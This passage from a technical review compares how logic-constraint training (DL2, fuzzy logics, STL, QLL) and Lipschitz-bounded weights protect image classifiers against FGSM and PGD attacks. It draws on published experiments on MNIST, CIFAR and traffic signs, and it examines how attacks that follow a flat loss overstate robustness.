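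where p is the true label's probability. This is the ordinary cross-entropy with the first 0.65 removed. Any point that maximises the cross-entropy also maximises the constraint loss, so a perfect attack on one would be a perfect attack on the other. The difference is that the constraint ignores attacked images on which the network still gives the true label more than 52%, whereas adversarial training keeps pushing the probability up.

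Casadio and colleagues instead pair adversarial training with standard robustness. This seems a looser match, because an attack on standard robustness maximizes the change in the outputs in any direction. It might make the network more confident in the right answer, which an attack on the label loss would never do.

Flinkow and colleagues extend the search from a small cube around an image to any box with fixed lower and upper limits for each input. They give the example of ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One condition requires that the network not rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice whenever another aircraft is distant and much slower. The output part of this condition joins four comparisons with "or", one for each alternative piece of advice. Adversarial training cannot directly express this condition, because the region does not surround a particular training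 example and no single answer is correct.

### Conditions imposed only at the training points

Some constraints involve no search. Fischer and colleagues distinguish global constraints, which cover inputs around the training images, from training-set constraints, which cover only the images. In the training-set version of the Lipschitz condition, the program picks two training images at random and requires the distance between their outputs to be less than L times the distance between the images.

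Such a condition doesn't limit the network's outputs for inputs between the training points. Suppose a network has one input and one output, L is 1, and the network outputs 0 and 0.5 for the training inputs 0 and 1. This pair meets the condition, but the network could still output 50 for the input 0.5, and no calculation at the two training points would reveal it. An FGSM attack tests points that this kind of training doesn't check, so a perfect score on a training-set constraint isn't evidence of resistance to FGSM. In Fischer and colleagues' tests, ordinary MNIST networks met the training-set robustness condition in 97.9% of cases and the global one in none, though the two versions also measure robustness differently.

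### When the gradient vanishes

DL2's loss is zero wherever the condition holds, by any margin, so its gradient is zero there too, and an attack that tries to maximise the loss has no direction to follow. Suppose the threshold is 0.52 and the network gives the true label a probability of 0.98 on the clean image. The loss is zero at the image and at every nearby point where the probability stays above 0.52. FGSM would return the original image, and PGD would stay where it started unless a random start landed on a point that violates the constraint. This looks like gradient masking by the network, but the attacker's choice of loss causes it.

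Fischer and colleagues' procedure partly avoids this because it minimises the loss of the negated condition, max(p − 0.52, 0). This loss is 0.46 at the clean image and falls as the probability p falls, so PGD has a slope to follow. Once p drops below 0.52 the loss is flat, so the search finds a violation but has no slope to lead it to a worse one, such as a point where p is only 0.10. Flinkow and colleagues, like Flinkow and Capucci, describe the inner search as maximising the constraint loss itself, and in that form the search can fail to start.

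Other differentiable logics score the same condition differently. Fuzzy logics give each formula a degree of truth from 0 to 1. Two others can give any real number: a logic named after signal temporal logic (STL), which originally described signals that change over time, and Flinkow and Capucci's Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). The table shows how each scores the condition that the true label's probability must be at least 0.52. It uses Łukasiewicz logic as the example of a fuzzy logic, and its STL values follow Flinkow and Capucci's convention that lower is better.

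| Logic | Value at probability 0.40 | Value at probability 0.98 | Gradient at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.12 | 0 | Zero |
| Fuzzy (Łukasiewicz) | 0.88 (degree of truth) | 1 (fully true) | Zero |
| STL | 0.12 | −0.46 | Not zero |
| QLL | 0.12 | −0.46 | Not zero |

STL and QLL omit the step that replaces negative values with zero. The value −0.46 means that the condition holds with a margin, and the value rises as an attacker lowers the probability. An attack can therefore start from an image where the condition holds easily and follow the gradient towards a violation.

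In fuzzy logics the gradient can also be zero while a condition is false. The Łukasiewicz rule for "and" is max(a + b − 1, 0), where a and b are degrees of truth. If both are 0.2, the result is 0, and raising either to 0.3 leaves it at 0. Fischer and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, and designed DL2 so that the gradient of its loss is not zero in such cases.

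A vanishing gradient weakens training in two ways. If the inner search misses a violation, the constraint loss is zero and the network gets only its ordinary training on that image. If the search finds violations, training stops correcting them as soon as the condition holds. The probability might then be 0.53 at the point that PGD found and 0.50 at a neighbouring point that it missed. With STL or QLL, training keeps raising the probability, which leaves a margin for points the search didn't reach.

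A missing gradient also weakens the test, because researchers measure constraint security with the same kind of attack, and a network can score well simply because the attack had no gradient to follow. Flinkow and Capucci therefore attacked each network twice, once with the loss of the logic used in training and once with QLL's loss. For MNIST networks trained with DL2 on a constraint that sets a threshold on the true label's score, constraint security was 100.0% under the attack with DL2's loss and 62.7% under the attack with QLL's.

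### What QLL does with "and"

For two conditions with values a and b, QLL replaces "a and b" with

(1/k) × log(eᵏᵃ + eᵏᵇ)

where k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The larger k is, the closer the result comes to the larger of a and b, which is the value of the worse condition. Take classification robustness again, and suppose the true label scores 5 and two wrong labels score 4.5 and 2. The condition holds, so DL2's loss and gradient are both zero. In QLL, the values of the comparisons with the wrong labels are −0.5 and −3. Flinkow and Capucci's formula also compares the true label with itself, which gives 0. With k = 1, the loss is log(1 + e^−0.5 + e^−3), or about 0.50. Its gradient pushes down the score of 4.5 about twelve times as hard as the score of 2, so training concentrates on the label most likely to overtake the true one.

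That loss is also the cross-entropy of the three scores. So with k = 1, training on classification robustness in QLL amounts to adversarial training with an extra loss on the clean images. Flinkow and Capucci used k = 5 for this condition, which is the same as multiplying all the scores by 5, computing the cross-entropy and dividing it by 5. If such a network is robust, much of its robustness is due to adversarial training.

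A gradient that stays nonzero after the constraint is met also has a drawback. Under standard robustness, the STL and QLL loss is the shift minus 10, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect the gradient. Training therefore reduces every shift as far as it can, whether the limit is 10 or 1. With DL2, the constraint stops affecting training once the outputs move by less than 10. An engineer who doesn't mind these smaller shifts may prefer DL2, because the network can use them to fit the labels.

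Flinkow and Capucci hypothesize that DL2 does worse than STL and QLL in their comparison on strong classification robustness because its gradient vanishes. They also suggest that the wider range of values in STL and QLL may help because it matches the cross-entropy better. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations, since STL and QLL both keep their gradients and use all real numbers as values.

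## Do networks trained on logical constraints resist gradient attacks?

Networks trained on logical constraints usually resist gradient attacks better than baseline networks, but no published comparison clearly shows them beating adversarial training. Some of the highest scores come from attacks that barely worked. Most of the studies used PGD or Auto-PGD. Nobody appears to have published the accuracy of a logic-trained network under FGSM, so conclusions about FGSM depend on results from stronger attacks and on formal proofs.

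### One small network, eight ways to train it

Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021) made the broadest comparison with adversarial training in *Property-driven Training*, an early version of *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. They used a network with one hidden layer and two sets of greyscale images, each with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing at 28 by 28 pixels. The other set, a reduced version of a German traffic-sign benchmark, has 12,660 training images and 4,170 test images at 48 by 48 pixels.

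They trained the network in eight ways, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The table gives the training loss and the clean accuracy for each.

| Training | Loss | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Cross-entropy on clean images | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Random augmentation | The same, with two random images added near each original | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| FGSM augmentation | The same, with two FGSM images added near each original | 88.8% | 94.5% |
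| Adversarial training | Cross-entropy on PGD images only | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Control | Clean cross-entropy + 0.2 × cross-entropy on PGD images | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| Standard robustness | Clean cross-entropy + 0.2 × DL2 loss | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Strong classification robustness | Clean cross-entropy + 0.2 × DL2 loss | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Lipschitz robustness | Clean cross-entropy + 0.2 × DL2 loss | 86.6% | 93.1% |

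Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points on clothing and 8.9 on traffic signs, whereas no constraint lowered it by more than 1.6. Much of this difference probably comes from how heavily each method weights the clean images, rather than from the logic. The control uses the same loss on attacked images as adversarial training, but at a fifth of the weight and alongside the full loss on clean images. It lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points on clothing and not at all on signs.

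Casadio and colleagues then attacked the networks with PGD at a range of budgets and plotted constraint security, the share of images for which the attack found no violation. In the later version of the paper, adversarial training defended best, followed by the Lipschitz constraint. The early version describes training on standard robustness as almost as good as adversarial training when the attack targets standard robustness, and reports that Lipschitz-trained networks reached 100% constraint security against that attack.

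Training with a constraint mainly protected networks against attacks on that same constraint. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness, or vice versa. The Lipschitz constraint was an exception, giving more protection than the standard robustness constraint against attacks on either. This fits the logical relationship between the two conditions, though the stricter limit in the Lipschitz condition may also have helped.

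Augmentation with FGSM images did worse than the baseline under attacks on all three conditions. Augmentation adds these images to the training set without renewing them at every step. An image that fooled the network early in training may no longer fool it later, so the network stops learning from it. The result also depended on network size, as augmentation beat the baseline in an 18-layer network but still did worse than every other defence.

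These networks are far smaller than those in most work on adversarial training. Casadio and colleagues mention a 2020 study that reported unstable protection against attacks from constraint training, but they did not see this instability in their own experiments.

### What a PGD score implies about FGSM

A network that withstands PGD will usually withstand FGSM at the same ε, because PGD searches the same region with more gradient steps. But failure under PGD is weak evidence of failure under FGSM. The collapsed networks from FGSM training had almost zero accuracy under PGD but over 90% under FGSM. Casadio and colleagues' ranking could therefore be different under FGSM.

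The attack on standard robustness also differs from FGSM because it is designed to move the outputs in any direction rather than to raise the label loss. The attack on strong classification robustness is closer to FGSM, since it is designed to lower the true label's score.

Plain FGSM cannot attack standard robustness because it computes its gradient at the original image, where the outputs haven't shifted yet. A shift of zero is the smallest possible, so the gradient there is zero or undefined, and FGSM has no direction to follow. The attacker needs to use a random start or the label loss instead. FGSM with the label loss works as usual on a logic-trained network, so the missing test would take very little computation.

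### Meeting the condition and still changing the label

In the later version of their paper, Casadio and colleagues checked some networks with the verifier Marabou, using only 30 hidden neurons and 200 test images to make this practical. For the Lipschitz-trained clothing network, Marabou verified standard robustness around every image, compared with 0.5% of images for the baseline. However, it verified that the network would predict the correct class under every permitted change for only 34% of images.

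The two results are compatible because standard robustness allowed the outputs to shift by 10. Suppose the network gives "coat" a score of 12 and "pullover" a score of 5. An attack that lowers the first to 8 and raises the second to 9 changes the label, though neither score moves by more than 4. With a limit of 10 per score, the label is only safe if it leads every other label by more than 20. In a softmax output, a lead of 20 would make the top label almost 500 million times as probable as the runner-up, so the condition protects the label only very loosely.

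A network can meet a limit on output shifts without becoming harder to fool. Dividing all its output scores by 20 leaves every label unchanged, and every adversarial example still works, but a shift of 150 becomes 7.5 and meets the limit. The label loss counteracts this shrinkage during training because it falls as the correct label's lead over the others grows on clean images. Some shrinkage could still occur, and a score for standard robustness doesn't show how much. Comparing each shift with the top label's lead would distinguish real stability from smaller output scores.

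The verifier was not run on any adversarially trained network, so it's unclear whether 34% is better or worse than adversarial training would achieve. The proof does show that no FGSM step of 0.1 can change the label for those 34% of images.

### High constraint security on MNIST and a drone

Fischer and colleagues evaluated their DL2 constraints with the same kind of measure, which they called constraint accuracy. Casadio and colleagues renamed it constraint security because it depends on an attack. Fischer and colleagues implemented several kinds of robustness constraint but, as Casadio and colleagues point out, did not indicate how their performance compares.

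Flinkow and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a far stricter version of standard robustness, which required that no output move by more than 0.05 when every pixel could change by up to 0.3. They tested the network with random points and with a modified Auto-PGD attack that used 20 steps and 30 restarts.

| Measure | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
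| Condition held at random points | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Constraint security | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

We can infer more about labels from these results than from a limit of 10. For at least 89.3% of the test images (96.96 + 92.38 − 100), the DL2 network must have classified the image correctly and the attack must have found no violation. If no output moves by more than 0.05, the label can change only where its lead is below 0.1. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network had 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε.

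The similarity may be misleading. AutoAttack tries to change the predicted label, while the attack on the DL2 network searched only for shifts in the outputs. If the second attack followed the DL2 loss, it had no gradient wherever the shift was below 0.05, and nearly every search on this network would start there. Flinkow and colleagues also chose the best of the last ten training epochs by its test scores, which tends to make results look slightly better. They did not include an adversarially trained network or a verifier.

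The fuzzy-logic network had almost the same constraint security as the DL2 network, but its clean accuracy was 10.7 points lower. A network's outputs are easier to keep stable if it also stops distinguishing between images, so constraint security and accuracy need to be read together.

The same study trained a controller for a gliding drone, which reads six measurements and moves the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight path. When the drone is close to its path, one condition limits how much the controller's output can change relative to its inputs, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.3. Constraint security on this condition was 0% for the baseline, 71.88% with DL2 and 93.75% with fuzzy logic. The typical output error rose from about 3% of the permitted range for the baseline to 15% with DL2 and 18% with fuzzy logic. The drone's security figures are all multiples of 1/64, so they probably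 come from only 64 test points.

Another condition requires an intermediate output when the drone is near the path and at a suitable angle. On this condition, DL2 reached 95.31% and four fuzzy logics reached 82.81% to 85.94%, so neither kind of logic was consistently better.

### A puzzle about fuzzy logic

An earlier comparison of five logics on traffic signs, summarised by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* (2024), found the same inconsistency. The constraint grouped related signs, such as all speed limits, and required the total probability of each group to be either very high or very low. It resembles DL2's constraint about photographs of people and doesn't require the network to keep its label under attack.

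| Training | Constraint met | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 99.39% | 34.76% |
| Yager | 90.06% | 33.44% |
| DL2 | 84.12% | 31.92% |
| Reichenbach | 79.76% | 28.00% |
| Łukasiewicz | 74.54% | 34.13% |
| Baseline | 22.15% | 56.73% |

Every logic made the network satisfy the constraint far more often but lowered clean accuracy by at least 22 points. Gödel logic gave the best result, which surprised Flinkow and colleagues. It scores "A and B" by the lower of the two degrees of truth, so training gets a gradient from only one condition at a time. In theory, this should make it worse for training than a logic in which both conditions contribute.

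### When the attack follows the wrong loss

Flinkow and Capucci later found that a similarly high score for Gödel logic depended almost entirely on the attack. They trained small convolutional networks with different logics, using five random seeds for each. They then ran Auto-PGD on every network twice, once with the loss from its own logic and once with the loss from QLL, the logic they had designed. Finally, they ran Marabou for up to 30 seconds on each image in a random subset to try to prove or disprove the condition.

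The table shows MNIST results for classification robustness, which requires the true label to keep the highest score. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Security, own loss | Security, QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6% | not applicable | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
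| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The Gödel network had the highest constraint security in the table but no verified robustness. Its degree of truth is 1 wherever the true label has the highest score, so the loss is flat there and gives the attack no gradient to follow. Points chosen by the attack satisfied the condition 94.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for random points within the budget, so the attack tested little more than random noise would. With the QLL loss, the same type of attack found violations for 99.7% of the images.

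Flinkow and Capucci's main table reports results from attacking each logic's network with that logic's own loss. The baseline has no logic of its own, so they attacked it with the QLL loss. The table therefore shows 94.7% for Gödel and 0.0% for the baseline, but under the same attack the figures are 0.3% and 0.0%.

The failure probably affects training as well as testing, and one of the dice experiments gives unusually direct evidence of this. The networks had to name the visible faces of a die in a photograph, and a constraint forbade them from naming two opposite faces. Training with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic produced the same average clean accuracy as the baseline (83.8%), the same verified satisfaction (12.4%), the same undecided share (5.6%) and the same variation between seeds. This suggests that the constraint never changed the weights. Yet when attacked with their own training losses,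 these networks had constraint security of 95.0% and 97.4%. When attacked with the QLL loss, both scored 55.3%, close to the baseline's 56.5%.

This may also explain why Gödel logic did so well on traffic signs in 2024. If that test used an attack with the Gödel loss, part of the 99.39% could come from violations that the attack missed. It can't be the whole explanation, because training on the constraint clearly changed those networks, reducing their clean accuracy by 22 points.

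The large gap between attacks also appears outside fuzzy logic. The next table compares DL2 with QLL on other conditions. For the clothing condition, the network may confuse a shirt with a coat, but when the image shows clothing, it must not score any type of footwear above the true label. The reverse applies to images of footwear. For the dice condition, the network must name exactly one face from each opposite pair.

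| Condition and budget | Training | Security, own loss | Security, QLL loss | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear, 0.1 | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% |
| | QLL, k = 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% |
| True label's score above 0.7, MNIST, 0.1 | DL2 | 100.0% | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| | QLL, k = 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| One face per pair, dice, 4/255 | DL2 | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2% |
| | QLL, k = 5 | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% |

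On the dice, the network trained with DL2 looks much better than the one trained with QLL when each is attacked using only its own loss, but worse under the other two tests. The dice results are imprecise because the test set has only 68 photographs. But the verifier and the QLL-loss attack rank the two networks in the same order in all three cases.

A verified condition may do little to keep the predicted label correct. On Fashion-MNIST, Flinkow and Capucci trained networks to keep the true label's raw score above 0.6. With QLL, constraint security was 100.0% and verified satisfaction was 99.0%, but clean accuracy was 86.7%. So about 13% of the images passed the attack test even though the network misclassified them before any attack. On the stricter condition that the true label must keep the highest score, verified satisfaction with QLL was 23.2% at a budget of 0.2.

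### How much of QLL's advantage comes from logic

Flinkow and Capucci report that QLL consistently outperforms the other logics. It does much better than DL2 and the fuzzy logics, but STL sometimes matches it. QLL and STL produced identical results on the limit for the true label's score, because the formula has no "and" or "or" and both logics treat a single comparison the same way. On the rule against naming opposite faces, the best QLL setting had 82.9% verified satisfaction and the best STL setting 82.4%, a negligible difference with so few photographs.

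The experiments also don't include an adversarially trained network for comparison. This matters most for classification robustness, where training with QLL is almost the same as adversarial training. QLL may do well here because of that similarity, while the other logics differ from adversarial training in ways that weaken the attack used in training. Including such a network could show whether the small difference between QLL and adversarial training helps.

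Even for QLL, there is a large gap between constraint security under attack (67.8%) and verified satisfaction (46.0%). The true satisfaction rate is somewhere between the two if the verifier's random subset is typical. Marabou ran out of time on 30.0% of the images, so many of them may be safe. Results also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for verified satisfaction. The verified figure is more dependable because the attack on the QLL networks used the same loss as their training, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on such attacks.

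Flinkow and Capucci call their experiments purely demonstrative, because the networks and datasets are too small to represent real applications. They chose small networks so that the verifier Marabou could check them. They also used the same settings for every logic, so a logic that did badly might do better with tuning. They have no theoretical bound linking a low constraint loss to verified satisfaction, so a network still has to go through the verifier after training.

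### What the proofs say about FGSM

An FGSM example lies within ε of the original image, so a proof that covers the whole region also rules out a successful FGSM attack. The QLL-trained MNIST networks must therefore have at least 46.0% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.2 on the images given to the verifier. At 0.1, the minimum is 88.2%, the share Marabou verified. Actual FGSM accuracy is probably higher at both budgets, because the verifier left some images undecided and FGSM misses many errors.

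This is good evidence that QLL training protects against FGSM better than no defence. Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, and Goodfellow and colleagues' had 10.6% at 0.25. Training with the fuzzy logics probably doesn't give this protection. The Gödel-trained MNIST networks behaved almost exactly like baselines under the QLL-loss attack, so ordinary FGSM would probably fool them about as often as it fools the baselines. One step along the gradient of the label loss might expose more of their weaknesses than 20 steps that follow the Gödel loss.

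Adversarial training has produced a better verified result than QLL. Wong and colleagues verified 96.8% of images at a budget of 0.1 for a small MNIST network trained on random-start FGSM examples, 8.6 points more than QLL. The comparison is rough because the network designs and verifiers differed, and the QLL networks trained at a budget of 0.2, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat at 0.1. Random-start FGSM training also takes the least compute of the effective forms of adversarial training and doesn't need a logical formula.

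## Do networks with bounded weights resist FGSM?

Networks with bounded weights resist FGSM somewhat better than baseline networks. In Cisse and colleagues' experiments, which also included adversarial training, the bound gave more protection against very small changes and much less against larger ones. Bounding the weights also lets researchers prove that no attack within a certain distance of an image can succeed, but that distance is usually far shorter than an FGSM step.

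### How limits on the layers limit the network

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, and the largest of them is its spectral norm. If two inputs lie 0.1 apart and the spectral norm is 3, the layer's outputs for them lie at most 0.3 apart. A ReLU never moves two values further apart. The worst-case factors of successive layers multiply, so

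L ≤ (spectral norm of layer 1) × (spectral norm of layer 2) × …

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network in the ℓ2 norm. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 could amplify a change 1,024 times. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the network never amplifies a change, however many layers it has.

Residual networks need an extra rule because they add the input of each block of layers to its output. Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, since both terms can change in the same direction. Cisse and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a weighted average, which brings the constant back to 1.

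The product can greatly overstate the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged and the true constant is 1. Measuring the weights of an ordinary network after training therefore rarely gives a useful bound. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, add that a more accurate estimate would not solve the problem, because ordinary training does nothing to push the decision boundary away from the images. They also point out that standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

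### From a bound to a guaranteed radius

Suppose a network has L = 1 and gives an image a score of 1.2 for "coat" and 1.0 for "pullover", with all other labels lower. To change the label, an attacker has to close a margin of 0.2. The most efficient way is to lower the first score by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1, which moves the scores by a Euclidean distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. Since L is 1, the image has to change by at least 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm. The general formula is

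guaranteed radius = margin / (√2 × L)

No attack can change the label within this radius, whether or not it uses gradients. Computing the radius takes a single forward pass, which is far less computation than running a verifier such as Marabou.

The guaranteed radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, so the true distance may be much larger. Because a network can give the same wrong label to every input within that radius, certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly and whose guaranteed radius is at least ε.

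### Keeping the limit during training

An ordinary training step pays no attention to singular values, so the engineer has to control them in some other way. Cisse and colleagues follow each step with a small correction:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This correction changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values above it. With β = 0.5, a value of 1.2 becomes 0.94 after one correction and 0.99 after two. On the CIFAR datasets, the team used a β of only 0.0003. A single correction then barely changes a value of 1.2, but a training run applies many thousands of them. In a fully connected network they examined, the singular values ended up tightly clustered around 1. These values are close to the limit, but the method doesn't guarantee that they stay within it, so it doesn't provide an exact certificate.

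Projection enforces a limit more directly. In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) trained for 15 steps without projection, then moved the weights towards the nearest weights that met their limits. For the Lipschitz limit of 0.8 per layer, this means reducing any singular value above 0.8 to 0.8. They ran 15 more rounds of projection after the last training step so that the finished network met the limits.

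Another approach is to store unrestricted numbers and compute each layer's weights from them with a formula that always keeps the weights within the limit. The simplest formula divides a matrix of these numbers by its spectral norm. Singular values of 2 and 0.5 then become 1 and 0.25, so the layer shrinks some differences between images to a quarter of their size. Over many layers, this shrinking can remove information the network needs to tell the classes apart.

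Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1 and they preserve every distance. In two dimensions, for example, a rotation is orthogonal whatever its angle, so training can adjust the angle without ever needing a correction. The matrix exponential extends this idea to larger matrices. The optimiser can also update an orthogonal matrix directly by multiplying it by a small rotation at each step.

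A guarantee also depends on correct code. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) report that their testing for *Orthogonium*, a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, uncovered critical errors in existing implementations. FGSM can help detect such errors, because if it changes a label within the guaranteed radius, the radius must have been miscalculated.

### FGSM against Parseval networks

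Cisse and colleagues trained 28-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked them with FGSM under the ℓ∞ norm. They measured each perturbation by the ratio of its Euclidean length to that of the image. The table gives this ratio as a percentage, along with each network's accuracy.

| Dataset and training | Clean | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 95.6% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
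| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.5% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 96.1% | 92.5% | 90.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 79.7% | 65.8% | 57.3% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.7% | 72.4% | 66.4% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, both | 80.2% | 73.4% | 67.2% | 58.9% | 39.6% |

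These attacks are weaker than those in most later tests on CIFAR-10, which use an ε of 8/255. If a typical pixel has about half the maximum brightness, a ratio of 2.2% corresponds to an ε of roughly 3/255. The team standardised the pixels before training, and if they measured the ratio after that step, ε would be about half as large.

The Parseval constraint beat the baseline at every perturbation size, by 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 11 on CIFAR-100. On a dataset of house numbers, where the baseline was already more robust, the gain was at most 1 point. The constraint did better than adversarial training at the two smallest sizes and worse at the two largest. At a perturbation size of 2.2% on CIFAR-10, it was almost 16 points behind. Cisse and colleagues conclude that the constraint protects the area immediately around each image and that adversarial training helps further away.

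The adversarially trained networks in this comparison may be less robust than their accuracy under FGSM suggests. Their training replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples, a method that often produces networks that resist FGSM but not PGD. The CIFAR-10 result is suspicious because the network's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points when the perturbation grew from 1% to 2.2%, while the baseline's fell by 9.4. A PGD test would show whether the network was robust at 2.2% or had masked its gradients.

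Combining the weight constraint with adversarial training gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 up to a ratio of 1%, but at 2.2% it did worse than either method alone. On smaller, fully connected networks, the combination was the most robust method on MNIST, and the constraint alone matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

The averaging rule for skip connections seems to matter. Without it, the constrained networks were 5.8 points less accurate than the baseline on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 at the largest perturbation. This fits the theory, since each ordinary skip connection can double the bound even when the weight matrices are perfectly orthogonal.

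### Adding a limit on how fast the classes separate

Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, tested Parseval training again and combined it with a second constraint, on the distances between images of different classes. For each class and each layer, they add up the similarities between images in the class and images outside it, and penalise the network if this total changes sharply from one layer to the next. The aim is to stop a single layer from pulling two classes apart, since a layer that separates very similar images may also amplify small perturbations.

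The penalty applies to averages over the training images, so unlike a Lipschitz bound, it can't guarantee anything about an individual image. It also allows a layer to stretch distances a little, which may give the network more freedom to fit the labels.

The team trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds for each method. Networks trained with both constraints were the most accurate under FGSM. They also required the largest changes on average under DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The experiments compared them with networks trained ordinarily or with only one of the constraints, but not with adversarially trained networks.

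They also don't isolate the effect of a small Lipschitz constant, because the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs according to how much they vary. When the inputs vary little, this can greatly amplify small differences, whatever the limits on the weight matrices. Graf and colleagues removed batch normalisation from their networks partly because it makes a Lipschitz limit hard to impose.

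### Twenty-five constrained networks against twenty-five ordinary ones

Graf and colleagues wanted to know how tightly they could constrain a network before it became less accurate. As a side experiment, they trained 25 constrained and 25 unconstrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them all. The constraint limited both each layer's Lipschitz constant, to 0.8, and how far its weights could move from their random starting values, so any difference between the two groups could come from either limit.

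The constrained networks lost less accuracy under FGSM, its ℓ2 version, and PGD in both norms. Both kinds of network did equally well under DeepFool and when the researchers blurred the images or reduced their contrast. Gaussian and uniform noise harmed the constrained networks more, which surprised Graf and colleagues. Lassance and colleagues had found the opposite under Gaussian noise, where combining Parseval training with their own penalty gave the best accuracy.

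The DeepFool result casts some doubt on the others. If images lay further from the decision boundary in the constrained networks, DeepFool should have needed larger changes to fool those networks. The fairest test would count an image as safe only if every attack failed on it, as AutoAttack does, but Graf and colleagues plot each attack separately. Gradient masking of the kind Croce and Hein describe probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because it arises when margins are very large. The unconstrained networks had the larger margins, so masking would have made them look more robust under FGSM and PGD.

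The choice of images also limits what the experiment can show. The researchers attacked 1,024 test images that all 50 networks had classified correctly. Both groups therefore started at 100%, so differences in clean accuracy couldn't affect the comparison. But networks of this kind classified only about half of the test images correctly, and the images that all 50 got right are probably easy ones with large margins. The constraint might have a different effect on harder images, and the scores are not comparable with robust accuracy on a full test set.

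### What an ℓ2 guarantee covers

As on MNIST, a faint FGSM perturbation has a large Euclidean length on CIFAR-10, whose colour images have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At an ε of 8/255, the FGSM step has an ℓ2 length of

√3072 × 8/255 = 1.74

before clipping. A common radius for certified accuracy on this dataset is 36/255, or about 0.14, which is 12 times shorter. The largest FGSM step that fits within that radius has an ε of 0.65/255, less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image.

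For a network with L = 1, certifying an image at the common radius of 0.14 requires a margin of 0.2. Certifying it against every ℓ2 change of length 1.74 would require a margin of 2.46. An image with a margin between these values is certified at 0.14, but the certificate doesn't show whether FGSM can fool the network at 8/255.

The outcome then depends on how the gradient is spread over the pixels. Suppose the margin is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient has length √2, the most that L = 1 allows. FGSM lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If the gradient has the same size at all 3,072 values, the margin falls by 2.46. If it has the same size at 100 values and is zero at the rest, the margin falls by only 0.44. FGSM would therefore change the label of an image with a margin of 1 in the first case but not in the second, although the guaranteed radius is 0.71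 in both.

An engineer can also bound the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm, which FGSM uses. Cisse and colleagues explain that this requires the absolute weights in each row of a matrix to add up to at most 1, but they experimented only with the ℓ2 version. A row of four weights of 0.5 meets the ℓ2 limit because its Euclidean length is 1. But its absolute weights add up to 2, so changing all four inputs by 0.1 can change the output by 0.2.

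With an ℓ∞ constant of 1, each score can move by at most ε, so the guaranteed radius is half the margin. A margin of 16/255, or about 0.06, would then be enough to rule out a successful FGSM step of 8/255. However, the limit also makes large margins harder to achieve. A unit that weights all 3,072 inputs equally can have weights of 0.018 under the ℓ2 limit, but only 0.0003 under the ℓ∞ limit. Its output becomes about 55 times smaller, so switching norms doesn't automatically give more protection.

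### Whether the margins shrink too

A small Lipschitz constant L doesn't by itself protect a network. Dividing all the final scores by the same number greater than 1 shrinks L and the output shifts, but it also shrinks the margin by the same factor. The guaranteed radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so it doesn't change, and the network is no harder to fool.

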